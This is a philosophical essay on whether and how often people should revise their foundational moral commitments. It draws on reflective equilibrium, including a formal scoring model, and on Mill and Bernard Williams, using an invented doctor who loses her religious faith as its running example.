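# Whether and How Often to Revise Foundational Moral Commitments

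## What foundational moral commitments are

A foundational moral commitment is a moral principle, a moral theory or a view of what morality is that many of a person's other moral judgments depend on, and that the person is prepared to keep acting on. Examples include a utilitarian's conviction that the right action is the one that does the most good, a pacifist's rule against killing, and a believer's view that right and wrong come from God. People sometimes give up such commitments, and philosophers disagree about how readily they should. A person who never reexamines a basic principle may live by a mistake for life, but reexamining it every week may leave them with nothing steady to plan by or hold on to when tempted.

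The disagreement is hard to follow because "changing one's moral views" can refer to several different events. An invented case helps distinguish them. A doctor never deceives her patients, even frightened ones who would plainly prefer a comforting story, because she believes God forbids lying. She later loses her faith.

### The levels of a moral outlook

The doctor's most specific moral views are judgments about particular cases, for example, that it would be wrong to tell this man that his scan was clear. Principles, such as the rule against deceiving patients, each cover many cases. Moral theories are even more general, and explain why the principles hold and what to do when principles conflict. For instance, a utilitarian traces the rule against deceit to the harm deceit does, while a Kantian traces it to respect for the patient as a rational being. Case judgments, principles and theories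 are all first-order moral views, meaning views about what is right, wrong, good or bad.

A metaethical view is about what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and what would make them true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants; anti-realists deny this. *Changing Your Metaethics* classifies "Killing people is wrong" as morality and "You shouldn't kill people because God prohibited it" as metaethics. People agree that murder is bad much more easily than they agree on what makes it bad.

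The doctor's view shows that the example is less clear-cut than it looks. It is a form of divine command theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* defines roughly as the view that morality somehow depends on God and that moral obligation consists in obeying his commands. But "because God forbids it" has two readings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* separates. On the normative reading, there is one supreme obligation, to obey God, and everyday duties follow from it once God has issued his commands. This is a very general first-order principle. On the metaethical reading, the claim is about what obligation is, perhaps that being obligatory just is a matter of God's having willed something. A person could accept that account and still think that nothing is obligatory, since God might not exist or might have commanded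 nothing. The doctor, like many people, may never have asked herself which of these she believes.

Neither moral theories nor judgments about particular cases always take priority. A person may correct a theory to fit a firm judgment about a case, or correct the judgment to fit the theory, until their moral views fit together as a whole, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

### Dependence, not certainty

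A moral commitment is more foundational the more of a person's outlook depends on it, regardless of how sure the person is of it. Someone may be completely certain that she ought to return her neighbour's ladder tomorrow, though almost none of her other views depend on it. A utilitarian may be only fairly confident of utilitarianism and yet derive from it his views on charity, diet, punishment and what career to follow. If he gave it up, he would have to find new defences for those views or drop them. A rough test of how foundational a commitment is, then, is how many other views would need a new defence without it.

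The test is hard to apply to oneself, because people can feel that everything depends on a belief when rather little does. *Changing Your Metaethics* imagines a panel of thinkers with rival metaethical views who all agree that killing is wrong. Each insists that morality falls apart if their own account of wrongness is false. At most one of these accounts is true, so if killing is in fact wrong, the other panelists have misjudged what their morality depends on.

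Foundational commitments also differ from the ones that make a person who she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* calls these "identity-conferring commitments" and associates the idea with the philosopher Bernard Williams, for whom a person who loses such a commitment loses her grip on what gives her life its individual character. A violinist's devotion to music might be part of who she is but support hardly any moral judgments, while a principle of fairness might support hundreds and never feel like part of anyone's self. Sometimes a single commitment is both foundational and identity-conferring. *Christian Moral Principles*, a work of Christian ethics, describes a basic commitment that organizes a mature person's entire life, including her other commitments, and the doctor's faith may well have been one.

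### Commitment and mere belief

On the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's definition, a commitment differs from an opinion because it is an intention to engage with something (a person, a goal, an activity, an identity) together with "a preparedness to see to it that that intention to engage persists", even when desires change or temptations arise. Shields (2025) adopts this definition in *On the value of changing your mind*. The depth of a commitment depends on what the person would do or resist to maintain the intention.

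Shields adapts one of Calhoun's examples, in which a student sincerely thinks he is committed to biology but drops the subject the first time he fails to get an A. He was mistaken, because what moved him was the picture of himself as an A student. On this account commitments are "made, not merely discovered", and saying that one has a commitment, or feeling sure of it, is not enough. But a person can make a commitment without consciously deciding to. Shields cites Ruth Chang's case of someone who lives with Harry for a few years and finds that her plans have come to include him, to the point where she would give him a kidney. Likewise, the doctor can be committed to honesty without ever having taken a vow.

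Belief differs from commitment in how clearly it is under our control. Boespflug and Jackson (2024), in *Doxastic Voluntarism*, describe the thesis that people control their beliefs voluntarily, often as directly as most of us can call up the image of a pine tree. Philosophers dispute that thesis, but hardly anyone disputes that a person can undertake to deal honestly with patients and then work at it. Someone can therefore hold a moral belief without the matching commitment, or the reverse. A student may find utilitarianism convincing and never give any money away, and the doctor may doubt, driving to work, that lying is always wrong and still tell the truth all day.

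Commitment also goes beyond ordinary intention. In *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, Alonso (2024) distinguishes them partly by how they respond to new reasons. A person can have a desire and still wonder what to do. An intention settles the matter and disposes the person to leave it settled unless relevant new reasons turn up. A commitment tends to survive even some of those reasons. In Alonso's example, someone is doodling in a coffee shop for no reason, and almost anything will end it, such as a pleasant neighbour walking in or a spouse wanting to run an errand. If an obnoxious neighbour walks in instead, doodling becomes a way to avoid him. The spouse's request no longer has the same effect, because the doodler has endorsed a reason to continue and thinks it outweighs the errand. Alonso concludes that commitment combines intention with endorsement, in particular the endorsement of a norm.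 Gary Chartier's definition, as quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, is less demanding and requires only a choice that the chooser treats as "not to be simply altered at will".

Calhoun's definition needs care when applied to morality. According to Golden's *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, Calhoun separates "substantive" commitments, which give shape to a life, from "normative" commitments to values and practical principles. Talk of engaging with something also suits marriages and careers better than rules. But the definition seems to need little stretching once a rule becomes a practice, as when the doctor intends to deal truthfully with patients and is ready to protect that intention.

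The other caution concerns untested commitments. Shields holds that it is unclear whether a person has any commitment until they have sacrificed something for it. That seems right about what observers can know, but a person can be ready to make a sacrifice before one is needed. A doctor who has never had to sacrifice anything to be honest may still be ready to do so. Tiberius (2018), in *Doing Valuable Time*, reports that Calhoun herself treats a life of long-term commitments as optional, a matter of "normative style".

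### Revision, drift and weakness of will

To reconsider a commitment is to reopen the question of whether to keep it, whatever the outcome. A person revises a commitment when they change it or give it up after reconsidering it. A doctor who spends a month rethinking her rule against deceit and decides to keep it has reconsidered the rule but did not revise it.

Drift is a change that the person neither decides on nor notices at the time. At thirty the doctor says "the cancer has spread". At fifty she says "let's see how things go", and there was no day on which she chose to become vaguer. Golden quotes Harry Frankfurt's observation that people who care about something are disposed to refresh the desire for it if it starts to fade. Drift sets in where that upkeep stops. It can end in exactly the place where revision would have ended, and two questionnaires twenty years apart would record the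 same change. The difference lies in what the person can say about it. Shields counts as changing one's mind only those cases in which people acknowledge an error of their own, and someone who has drifted acknowledges nothing; she may sincerely report that she has always thought this way. (The essay *Big Decisions* (2017) sets drifting beside converting as ways in which a life changes course. Drift in a single commitment can be a much smaller thing.)

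Weakness of will is harder to classify. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) contrasts the traditional view with a newer one. On the traditional view, weak-willed people act against what they judge best. The doctor, exhausted at midnight, tells a patient that everything looks fine while knowing that she is doing wrong. She still holds her commitment but fails to live up to it. The philosopher Richard Holton proposed instead that, in the central cases, people fail to act on an intention, having revised it when they should not have. On his account, the doctor persuades herself that the rule was never meant for patients like this one.

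Holton also claimed that his account captured what ordinary people mean by the phrase. Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, record that later writers questioned this and that Holton grew less sure of it. *What in the world is weakness of will?* says of his earlier claim that "He should have known better." The argument over usage matters little here, since both things plainly happen. The important point is that Holton's weak-willed doctor really has revised her rule, if only for a night. Nobody can tell her revision from a respectable one without some view of how good the grounds for revising have to be.

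Applying an old principle to new facts does not revise the principle. Suppose the doctor learns that patients hear "the treatment is working" as "I am going to be cured". She stops saying it because she still holds to her rule against deceit.

### Three separate questions

The question of how readily people should change their foundational commitments has three parts. The first is how often a person should reconsider them, the second is how strong the grounds must be before she changes anything, and the third is how she should treat a change when it comes. She might treat it as a correction to act on right away, or as a major event that calls for delay, advice and perhaps some explanation to the people who relied on her.

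Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose, for simplicity, that each review of a principle is independent of the last. One person reviews her basic principle every year for forty years, but demands such strong grounds that each review has a 1 per cent chance of changing it. Her chance of changing it at least once is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. Another person reviews his principle only twice in his life, but is persuaded so easily that each review has a 50 per cent chance of changing it. His chance is 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent, so he is more than twice as likely to change his principle even though she reviews hers twenty times as often.

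Praise for open-mindedness tends to blur the difference between being willing to reconsider one's views and actually changing them. Shields quotes Martha Nussbaum's tribute to the philosopher Hilary Putnam for "a perpetual willingness to subject oneself to reason's critique". Read strictly, this praises readiness to reconsider, and a person could have that willingness and keep the same views after every critique. Putnam also had a reputation for changing his views, which is a separate trait. Neither trait determines how a person should handle a change. Someone who changes once in a lifetime might treat the change as unimportant, while someone who changes every few years might wait six months each time before acting on it.

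### The doctor loses her faith

When the doctor stops believing in God, she changes a belief about what exists. Whether any of her moral views also change depends on which reading of "God forbids it" she held.

If she held the normative reading, she can keep her most basic principle. The *Theological Voluntarism* entry compares this to an army left with no lieutenants by a glitch in promotions, where it would still be true that privates ought to obey lieutenants. She can likewise go on thinking that any God would deserve obedience, but with no God to obey, her rule against lying has lost its support. By the definitions above, she has not revised her foundation, because she is applying an old principle to a new fact. Even so, the change may unsettle more of her outlook than most revisions would.

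If she held the metaethical reading, her position is like that of someone who defines sin as an offence against God and then decides that there is no God. That person can keep the definition and conclude that there are no sins. The doctor could likewise keep her account of wrongness and conclude that nothing is wrong. Or she could drop the account because she finds it more obvious that lying to the sick is wrong than that wrongness has anything to do with God. That would revise her metaethical view and leave her first-order view unchanged.

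Several things might change in her outlook:

- the reason she gives for telling the truth, which might become the patient's right to make his own decisions, or the harm that lies do;
- the strictness of the rule, since a divine command may allow no exceptions, while a concern for patients' choices might allow one for a patient who begs not to know;
- her other religious duties, such as prayer or keeping a day of rest, if they had the same support;
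- her view of what "wrong" means, or whether anything is.

She may still judge that it would be wrong to tell the man his scan was clear. She may also behave on the ward exactly as before, out of habit, affection for her patients or respect for the hospital's rules. Her intention to be truthful with them, and her readiness to protect that intention, may outlast her original reason for it.

The commitment could also weaken while every moral belief stays in place. Kauppinen (2019), in *Review of Doing Valuable Time by Cheshire Calhoun*, mentions that losing religious faith might estrange a person from her own outlook, in Calhoun's sense. Tiberius quotes Calhoun's description of that state, in which the person still thinks this is the outlook she wants to have but no longer feels capable of being someone it moves. Kauppinen contrasts this with the crisis of Leo Tolstoy, who was spending his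 time as he thought he had most reason to, but began to doubt whether those reasons were genuine in a world without divine purpose. A doctor in Calhoun's condition would still believe in honesty but no longer be moved by it, while a doctor in Tolstoy's would question whether there was ever any point to it.

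## The case for keeping every moral commitment open to revision

The usual philosophical case for open-mindedness about morality rests on the idea that a moral belief is justified when it is in reflective equilibrium with a person's other beliefs. Even her most basic principles can therefore lose their justification when her other beliefs change. John Rawls gave this account its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, seeking reflective equilibrium is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers who never mention it are probably using it whenever they test a principle against examples.

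### How reflective equilibrium works

Suppose the doctor who has lost her faith wants to work out what she now thinks about honesty. Rawls would have her start only from her considered moral judgments, the ones she makes when she knows the relevant facts, is neither frightened nor upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. That rules out what she thinks at midnight after a double shift, and what she thinks about admitting mistakes while a patient is suing her. Considered judgments can be as specific as "it would be wrong to tell this man that his scan was clear" or as general as "people are entitled to know what is happening to their own bodies".

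She then looks for principles that would explain these judgments and extend them to cases she has not thought about. No principle is likely to fit every judgment, and changing a principle or a judgment can create a conflict elsewhere, so she has to keep revising her principles and judgments until they are all consistent.

How much this changes her depends on how widely she looks. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she looks only for principles that match what she already thought, and corrects a few irregularities. Rawls described this version without endorsing it. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as what psychologists know about how patients take bad news. If she first thought that frightened patients are happier not knowing, then learned that most of them guess anyway, she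 might drop that judgment and any principle she had based on it. Ideally, she would consider every plausible principle and every argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and he compared his theory of justice with only a few familiar alternatives.

The method of reflective equilibrium exempts no belief from revision. Rawls relied heavily on convictions such as the wrongness of racial discrimination and religious intolerance, but he treated even these as only "provisional fixed points". In reflective equilibrium, a belief can be justified only by its fit with everything else, so no belief can have the independent justification it would need to be exempt. Beisbart and Brun (2024) point out in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that virtually every version of the method, however sketchy, leaves all beliefs open to revision.

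Defenders of reflective equilibrium are answering critics who find the method empty. Peter Singer, for example, calls it "close to vacuous" because its defenders can absorb any criticism of how people reason about morality by treating the criticism as one more thing to reflect on. T. M. Scanlon had already conceded most of this charge, but he replied that the method does exclude the idea that we can identify some class of moral beliefs in advance as already justified or as unfit for consideration.

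But some beliefs that are open to revision will turn out not to need it. The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that our initial beliefs deserve a modest presumption in their favour, and that we should not give them up without a reason. It is much less clear how much revision the method would lead to.

### A formal model

That depends on what the person is trying to achieve when she adjusts her beliefs. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) defines this aim in a model simple enough to run on a computer. The model starts from a fixed list of sentences about some topic, their negations, and the logical relations among them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may conflict in ways she has not noticed, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of sentences, which serve as its principles, and its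 content is everything that follows from them.

Three measures grade a combination of commitments and theory:

- Account is the degree to which the theory matches the commitments. It falls with each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and falls less with each implication of the theory that the person has not accepted.
- Systematicity is a measure of simplicity. It is higher when fewer principles have more consequences.
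- Faithfulness is the degree to which the person's initial commitments survive. Dropping or denying one of them lowers it, while adding new commitments costs nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · account(C, T) + α_S · systematicity(T) + α_F · faithfulness(C | C₀)

Here C stands for the present commitments, T for the theory and C₀ for the initial commitments. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues set α_A at 0.35, α_S at 0.55 and α_F at 0.1 in their examples.

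Each measure has the form 1 − x². For account and faithfulness, x is the number of mismatches divided by the number of sentences on the list, counting a sentence and its negation as one. An implication that the person has not accepted counts as 0.3 of a mismatch in account. For systematicity, x is the number of principles beyond the first, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content. Because x is squared, each additional mismatch lowers the score more than the one before it.

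The person chooses the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This process always ends, because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls.

One of the paper's four examples suits the doctor well, once invented sentences replace its bare symbols. Suppose she starts with five judgments:

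- It would be wrong to tell a patient a trivial lie that would neither comfort nor upset him.
- It would be wrong to tell this man that his scan was clear.
- It would be wrong to tell a healthy woman that she is dying.
- It would be wrong to pass off a sugar pill as a drug to calm someone.
- A doctor should not bring up a bad prognosis until the patient asks.

The list has seven sentences, of which five are judgments and two are principles. The first principle, "Never deceive a patient", implies the first four judgments but nothing about the fifth, assuming that keeping quiet is not deceiving. The second, "Always spare the patient as much distress as possible", implies the third and fifth but contradicts the judgments about the scan and the sugar pill.

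With the paper's weights, the doctor ends up with the rule against deceit as her only principle and must decide whether to keep the fifth judgment. If she keeps it, her theory does not imply one of her seven commitments, so account is 1 − (1/7)², or 48/49. If she drops it, account is 1, but she has lost one of her initial commitments, so faithfulness is 48/49. Systematicity is 1 in both cases.

| | Account | Faithfulness | Score with α_A = 0.35, α_F = 0.1 | Score with α_A = 0.1, α_F = 0.35 |
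|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the fifth judgment | 48/49 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| She drops it | 1 | 48/49 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

She drops the judgment under the paper's weights but keeps it if the weights on account and faithfulness are swapped. She drops it even though it contradicts nothing she believes, because her theory gives her no reason for it, and in this model an unexplained commitment counts against her as heavily as a contradicted one.

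The weight on faithfulness also determines how many judgments she revises on a longer list of sentences. Suppose nine of her initial commitments on such a list are unconnected to her theory in this way. If she drops d of them, her score falls in proportion to α_F·d² + α_A·(9 − d)². That loss is smallest when the share she drops is α_A/(α_A + α_F). She therefore drops seven of the nine with the paper's weights, two if the two weights are swapped, and all nine if faithfulness has no weight.

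Richard Brandt and others have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and this complaint has no answer until someone sets the model's weights. Beisbart and colleagues leave open who should. Particular weights may be part of the method, they may vary with the topic, or each person may be free to choose her own, in which case the method gives rather little advice. Their tests were fairly encouraging, with 95 per cent of 500 runs from random starting commitments ending in the best available combination. But in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran the model and three variants over a much broader range of settings and found that the results depended crucially on the weights and the number of sentences. They declined to draw any general conclusion about how well the models perform.

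The model is best taken as a demonstration that the method can be stated consistently and involves trade-offs. It represents only the narrow form, although its designers suggest ways to add background theories. It also gives every commitment equal weight, so the doctor's view on trivial lies matters as much as her view on telling a healthy woman she is dying.

### Which belief should give way?

Someone who finds that a moral principle conflicts with one of her judgments must decide which to give up. *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification* (Fanselow 2011) introduces this problem with a well-known case from Gilbert Harman. A surgeon could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy man, who is in hospital for routine tests, and giving them his organs. Act-utilitarianism, which applies the utilitarian test to each act separately, implies that the surgeon should do it. Nearly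 everyone thinks that would be wrong, and many philosophers conclude that act-utilitarianism is false.

The conclusion needs a further premise. It would follow if every conflict with an intuition refuted a theory, but nobody accepts that, partly because our intuitions conflict with one another. Kwame Anthony Appiah complains that reflective equilibrium does not help here and may be "another name for the problem rather than the solution to it".

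The formal model's answer is to make whichever change leaves the highest total score, but sometimes there is a tie. Suppose the doctor had initially thought that the sugar pill was fine, with her other four judgments unchanged. Each principle would then imply three of her five judgments and contradict one, and the simulation would pick between the principles at random. One different judgment about a sugar pill would thus make her choice of basic principle a matter of luck. Rawls accepted that one person might be able to reach more than one equilibrium, depending on where she started and how her reflection went.

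Fanselow proposes that, in such conflicts, a person should keep the belief that contributes most to the overall coherence of everything they believe. He thinks this rule also explains why the intuitions that survive reflection deserve some trust, since they contribute to that coherence.

Fanselow's rule seems to favour foundational commitments, since giving one up will usually reduce coherence more than giving up a judgment about one case. A utilitarian who derives many of his views from a single principle would have a strong reason to keep it and to overcome his horror at the transplant. But the rule protects a foundation only as long as nothing else can support the same judgments. Once the doctor sees that respect for patients' choices would support nearly all the judgments she used to derive from God's commands, the old foundation contributes much less to coherence than it did. Fanselow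 denies that the method protects deeply held intuitions from revision, and uses the duty to help the worst off as a test case to show that it can overturn them.

Another answer would be to keep whichever belief one is surer of. Rawls went some way towards this by discarding, before reflection starts, judgments that people make hesitantly or with little confidence. Scanlon defends a milder version as a practical compromise, since nobody can account for every judgment. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence in a judgment makes it likely to be rejected during reflection but is no reason to discard it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who is still somewhat drawn to equality and liberty, but is neither confident in them nor clear about what they involve. Rawls's filter would remove the judgments that might have led this person to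 better commitments.

Raz seems to have the stronger argument about foundational commitments. Someone who has lived by a principle for decades is likely to feel confident of it and of the judgments she derived from it, and her first doubts are likely to be faint. Giving confident judgments more weight is reasonable if she became confident by thinking about them, but if her confidence came from repetition or from the people around her, the extra weight only makes her errors harder to find.

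### Arguments for revising often

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave a reason to look for possible revisions to one's commitments, beyond accepting that they are revisable. However true an opinion may be, he wrote, people who do not discuss it "fully, frequently, and fearlessly" will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". He thought that people who never hear their beliefs challenged first forget the grounds for them and eventually lose much of their meaning. His main example was the Christians of his day, who sincerely assented to the New Testament's teaching about wealth and humility but took their standards of conduct from the customs of their class or nation.

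Mill wanted people to debate their beliefs frequently, not necessarily to revise them often. The doctor would fully satisfy him if she defended her rule against deceit every year and kept it every time. He even suggested that teachers invent a substitute for real opponents once everyone had come to agree on a truth. His argument therefore supports reconsidering beliefs regularly but revising only those that fail the test of debate. It also rests on the psychological claim that beliefs lose their force without debate, which may not always hold. A doctor who tells people hard truths every week may keep her principle alive by practising it, without debating it. Bernard Williams also thought that reflection could destroy moral knowledge as well as strengthen it.

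Mill's argument applies even to true beliefs. The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that some of ours are probably false, and seriously so. Most societies in history have done terrible things without recognizing them as wrong, slavery being the obvious example, and it would be surprising if ours were the exception. He adds that there are many separate ways in which we might be going badly wrong, for instance in how we treat animals, prisoners, foreigners or future generations. Each possibility may seem unlikely taken alone. But if there were fifteen of them, each with a 5 per cent chance of being real and each independent of the others, the chance that at least one was real would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. (These figures are only an illustration.)

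Williams concludes that a society should treat finding its moral mistakes as urgent, and should keep enough resources and flexibility in reserve to change course quickly once it finds them. That seems right, but an individual cannot work out from it how often to revise her own foundations. The argument gives her no way to tell which of her beliefs is mistaken, and the mistake may not be in a foundation at all. Slaveholders who declared that all men are created equal, for example, needed to apply their principle more than to replace it. A high rate of error also favours frequent revision only if revisions tend to remove errors. People who had recently abandoned the morality they grew up with committed some of the worst crimes of the twentieth century. Defenders of frequent revision therefore need evidence that changes of foundation are usually improvements, which past errors alone do not provide.

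Shields values changes of mind for a different reason, which is that they reveal a person's motives. People are good at appearing to care about truth when they do not. A public relations officer defending a corporation will present arguments and evidence as if only their merit mattered. So will someone whose political opinions mainly serve to please her own side, often without realizing it. Shields argues that the best sign of a real commitment to truth is changing one's mind in response to evidence when doing so is likely to hurt one's own interests, because nothing does more to rule out an ulterior motive. One of his examples is Diane Ravitch, an education official under the first President Bush, who promoted standardized testing for years and then turned against it after seeing the results. Shields even concludes that an ideal thinker must have some false beliefs or bad habits of thought,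 since someone who was right from the start would never have the chance to prove her commitment in this way.

This is a persuasive account of whom to trust, but it is less useful as a guide to one's own conduct, because a person who changed her mind in order to look committed to truth would have the kind of ulterior motive the test is meant to exclude. Changing one's mind also becomes a weaker sign of that commitment as people admire it more. Shields mentions the biologist Daniel Bolnick, who asked a journal to retract one of his published results after finding that faulty code had produced it, and a journalist who thought society should give him a prize. If such prizes became common, retractions would be weaker evidence of a commitment to truth. Moral conversions are also hard to judge by this test, because a convert often loses one set of friends and gains another, and it may be hard even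 for her to tell whether she is better off.

Putnam, the standard example of a philosopher who changed his mind, admired Rudolf Carnap for so often saying "I used to think" and "I now think". The philosopher Alexandra Plakias wonders, in Oxford University Press's *Let people change their minds*, why anyone finds such changes remarkable. Philosophers spend their careers hearing strong arguments against their positions from colleagues who are at least as intelligent as they are, and some of those colleagues have thought about the question for longer. It ought to be more surprising that they change their minds so seldom. (Repeated surveys of philosophers give some idea of how seldom.)

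Plakias asks how often is too often to change one's mind but never gives a number, because people can change positions frequently for different reasons. One person may make up his mind too fast, while another considers every serious objection carefully. A third may change only the position he argues for, without believing any of the positions he defends. Plakias does not object to that last practice, provided the philosopher believes in the larger project of inquiry, and compares philosophers to lawyers, who must defend a position well but need not believe it.

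The comparison is more useful for published arguments than for commitments that other people rely on. The doctor can argue against truth-telling at a conference and still be honest with her patients the next day. If she gave up the commitment itself each time she lost an argument, her patients would not know what to expect from her. Plakias's list of causes still applies, however. A person who has changed her basic principle four times in ten years cannot tell from the number alone whether she met four good arguments or adopted each principle too quickly, so she would do well to ask which happened.

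### Does the method only tidy up prejudice?

This case assumes that reflection tends to improve the commitments a person starts with, which critics of reflective equilibrium doubt. Brandt argued that initial confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible, so a person who makes her beliefs fit together may end up with a consistent fiction. R. M. Hare and Singer suspected that many of our moral intuitions come from prejudice or religious upbringing, and Singer later added evolution as another source. Most people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. Singer thinks people judge the cases differently only because our ancestors could kill at close quarters but had no means of killing like diverting a trolley.

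The objection succeeds against the narrow form. Suppose the doctor grew up believing that women cannot cope with bad news. If she looks only for principles that fit what she already thinks, her prejudice may well survive as part of an elegant theory of when to protect fragile patients. The formal model has the same weakness, because faithfulness counts in favor of keeping an initial commitment regardless of where she got it.

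In the wide form, the doctor must also consider rival principles, evidence about how women respond to bad news, and the most likely explanation of how she came to hold her belief. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide form after Rawls, added that background theories should have some support independent of the moral judgments they help to justify. If the doctor's theory of female psychology rests on her conviction that women need protecting, she cannot use the theory to support that conviction. Beisbart and Brun would treat suspect intuitions similarly. They would use the best available account of when intuitions are reliable to help decide which ones to reject. They would not filter intuitions out beforehand, because any filter needs a justification too.

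This is a good reply, but it assumes that a person who knows about biases in general can recognize her own, and there is some evidence against that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems swayed even professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Reflection may also be unable to correct some starting points. A person with an unshakable conviction that killing at random is a duty might reflect on everything and still believe it. Defenders of the method compare him to a scientist with an unshakable belief in creationism, whose bad results do not discredit scientific procedure. That comparison is a fair defense of the method, but it does not reassure someone who wonders whether she is in that position herself.

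Michael DePaul's radical version goes furthest to meet the charge of prejudice. On his view, the beliefs a person starts with have no priority over those she forms along the way, and she may undergo a complete conversion, for instance on reading Marx or Nietzsche. In the formal model, this resembles giving faithfulness no weight. She then has no reason to keep a prejudice merely because she started with it, but the same is true of her belief that cruelty is wrong, and reading a persuasive enough book could lead her to abandon that too. Since this freedom lets her abandon a good upbringing as well as a bad one, how much of it she should want depends on how far she trusts her judgment in the middle of a conversion.

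### When to start again

Reflective equilibrium does not specify how often a person should go through the process. In the formal model, the process stops when neither the theory nor the commitments would change, but the model has no rule for restarting it. The wide form, taken literally, would never stop, because people keep producing new principles and arguments. Rawls's more modest practice of comparing a few serious alternatives does end, but he did not say how often to repeat it.

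The review schedule can make a large difference even without new evidence. With the cautious weights (0.1 for account and 0.35 for faithfulness), the doctor with nine commitments unconnected to her theory drops two and keeps seven. A year later, she might review her outlook again, keeping the same theory but treating the beliefs she has by then as her initial commitments. The two she dropped would no longer count against her, and the same calculation would lead her to drop two more. Further annual reviews would leave her with four, then three, then two, where she would stop. She would reach two after five cautious reviews, while a person with the paper's much bolder weights would reach two after one.

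She could avoid this by always measuring faithfulness against her original list. But then having held a belief at twenty would always count in favour of readopting it, even if she has since had good reason to abandon it. Under the model, she has to decide for herself which list to use and when to begin again, and the score doesn't account for the time another review would take or the plans it would disrupt.

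## The case that moral reflection can do harm

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued that reflection can make people lose knowledge. He called this conclusion un-Socratic, since Socrates expected people to gain knowledge by examining their beliefs. While Mill had worried about beliefs that nobody debates, Williams worried that some moral knowledge lasts only if people don't examine it too closely.

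### What reflection destroys

Williams's argument depends on a contrast between very general moral words, such as "good", "right" and "ought", and more specific ones, such as "treachery", "cruel" and "chaste". Philosophers call the concepts that the specific words express "thick". A thick concept describes, so a person who applies it can be wrong about the facts, and it also evaluates, so applying it usually gives people a reason to act. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (A. W. Moore, 2003) gives the example of infidelity. Accusing a man of infidelity means holding something against him, but the accusation is false if he never broke an agreement.

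Hare thought that analysis could separate the descriptive part of a moral concept from the evaluative part. On his account, "cowardly" means roughly "responds to danger in such-and-such a way, and one ought not to respond like that". Someone who stopped caring about chastity could then keep the descriptive part of the concept and lose no knowledge. Williams denied that the concept has a separable descriptive part. An outsider who could not see why a community valued chastity would not know how to apply the word to new cases, such as a widow who remarries within a month or a nun who writes love poems.

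Williams called a society with as little general reflection as possible "hypertraditional". People in such a village might use the word "chaste" every day without ever having asked whether they should. A villager who says her neighbour is chaste would take it back if she learned of an affair, and she believes it because of the facts that make it true. Williams concludes that she knows her neighbour is chaste. She doesn't need an answer to people who think chastity is unimportant, because she has never met any.

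Then the villagers begin to reflect. Perhaps they learn that other peoples manage without the concept of chastity, or that their ancestors prized chastity mainly to settle who inherited land. On Moore's account, discoveries about history or human nature show that some of the beliefs that gave the concept its point were false. A concept can't itself be true or false, but people stop wanting to think in those terms. They can still say who slept with whom, but they can no longer sincerely think what the villager knew about her neighbour, much as an atheist can't sincerely call a building holy. Williams wrote that modern societies have given up the concept of chastity, lost hold of it or drifted away from it, so a society can lose a concept by drift as well as by revision.

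Thinking can destroy knowledge in more ordinary ways too. A juggler who attends to his hands may drop the balls, and a flustered examinee who wonders why she is about to write "Early Gothic" may no longer know that it is the right answer. Both can recover by calming down, but Williams's villagers cannot recover while they remember why they stopped using the concept. Changed social conditions might bring it back, but only if people no longer thought about what they were doing.

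People who have stopped using a moral concept after reflecting on it cannot simply decide to start using it again. Moore compares the concepts of Euclidean geometry, which do not fit physical space but which anyone can still use to work out the angles of a Euclidean triangle without committing to anything. Calling a woman unchaste in earnest requires the speaker to hold it against her. Similarly, if people used a concept to draw a distinction they believed to be genetic, and then found no genetic difference, they could use it again only if they were confident that the distinction was worth drawing, despite knowing that it does not correspond to any real difference.

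According to Altham's *Reflection and confidence* (1995), Williams also denied that more reflection could replace the old ethical knowledge with new knowledge, because neither practical reason nor human nature provides a secure foundation for it. But he did not advise people to stop reflecting, since stopping would not restore what they had lost and would make them somewhat less honest with themselves.

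The doctor's rule against deceit may depend on a concept of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) lists "lie" among Williams's examples, along with "coward", "brutality" and "gratitude". If she came to see lying as just another way of producing beliefs in patients, with good or bad effects, she would still know which of her statements were false, but she would have lost the thought that used to stop her from making them.

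### Confidence in place of certainty

Williams thought that reflective people could have confidence in their values even if they had little ethical knowledge. A confident person acts on her values and stands up for them without supposing that she could prove them to someone who started from different values. Williams also rejected the idea that people without ethical knowledge can only choose their values, because conviction is partly passive and nobody becomes convinced of something by deciding to be.

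In Altham's summary, such confidence can survive reflection but does not come from it. People have it when social conditions are favourable. A doctor whose teachers, colleagues and patients all expect honesty may stay confident that honesty is right, however many arguments she hears against it. She might lose that confidence without hearing any argument if she moved to a hospital where everyone lied to be kind.

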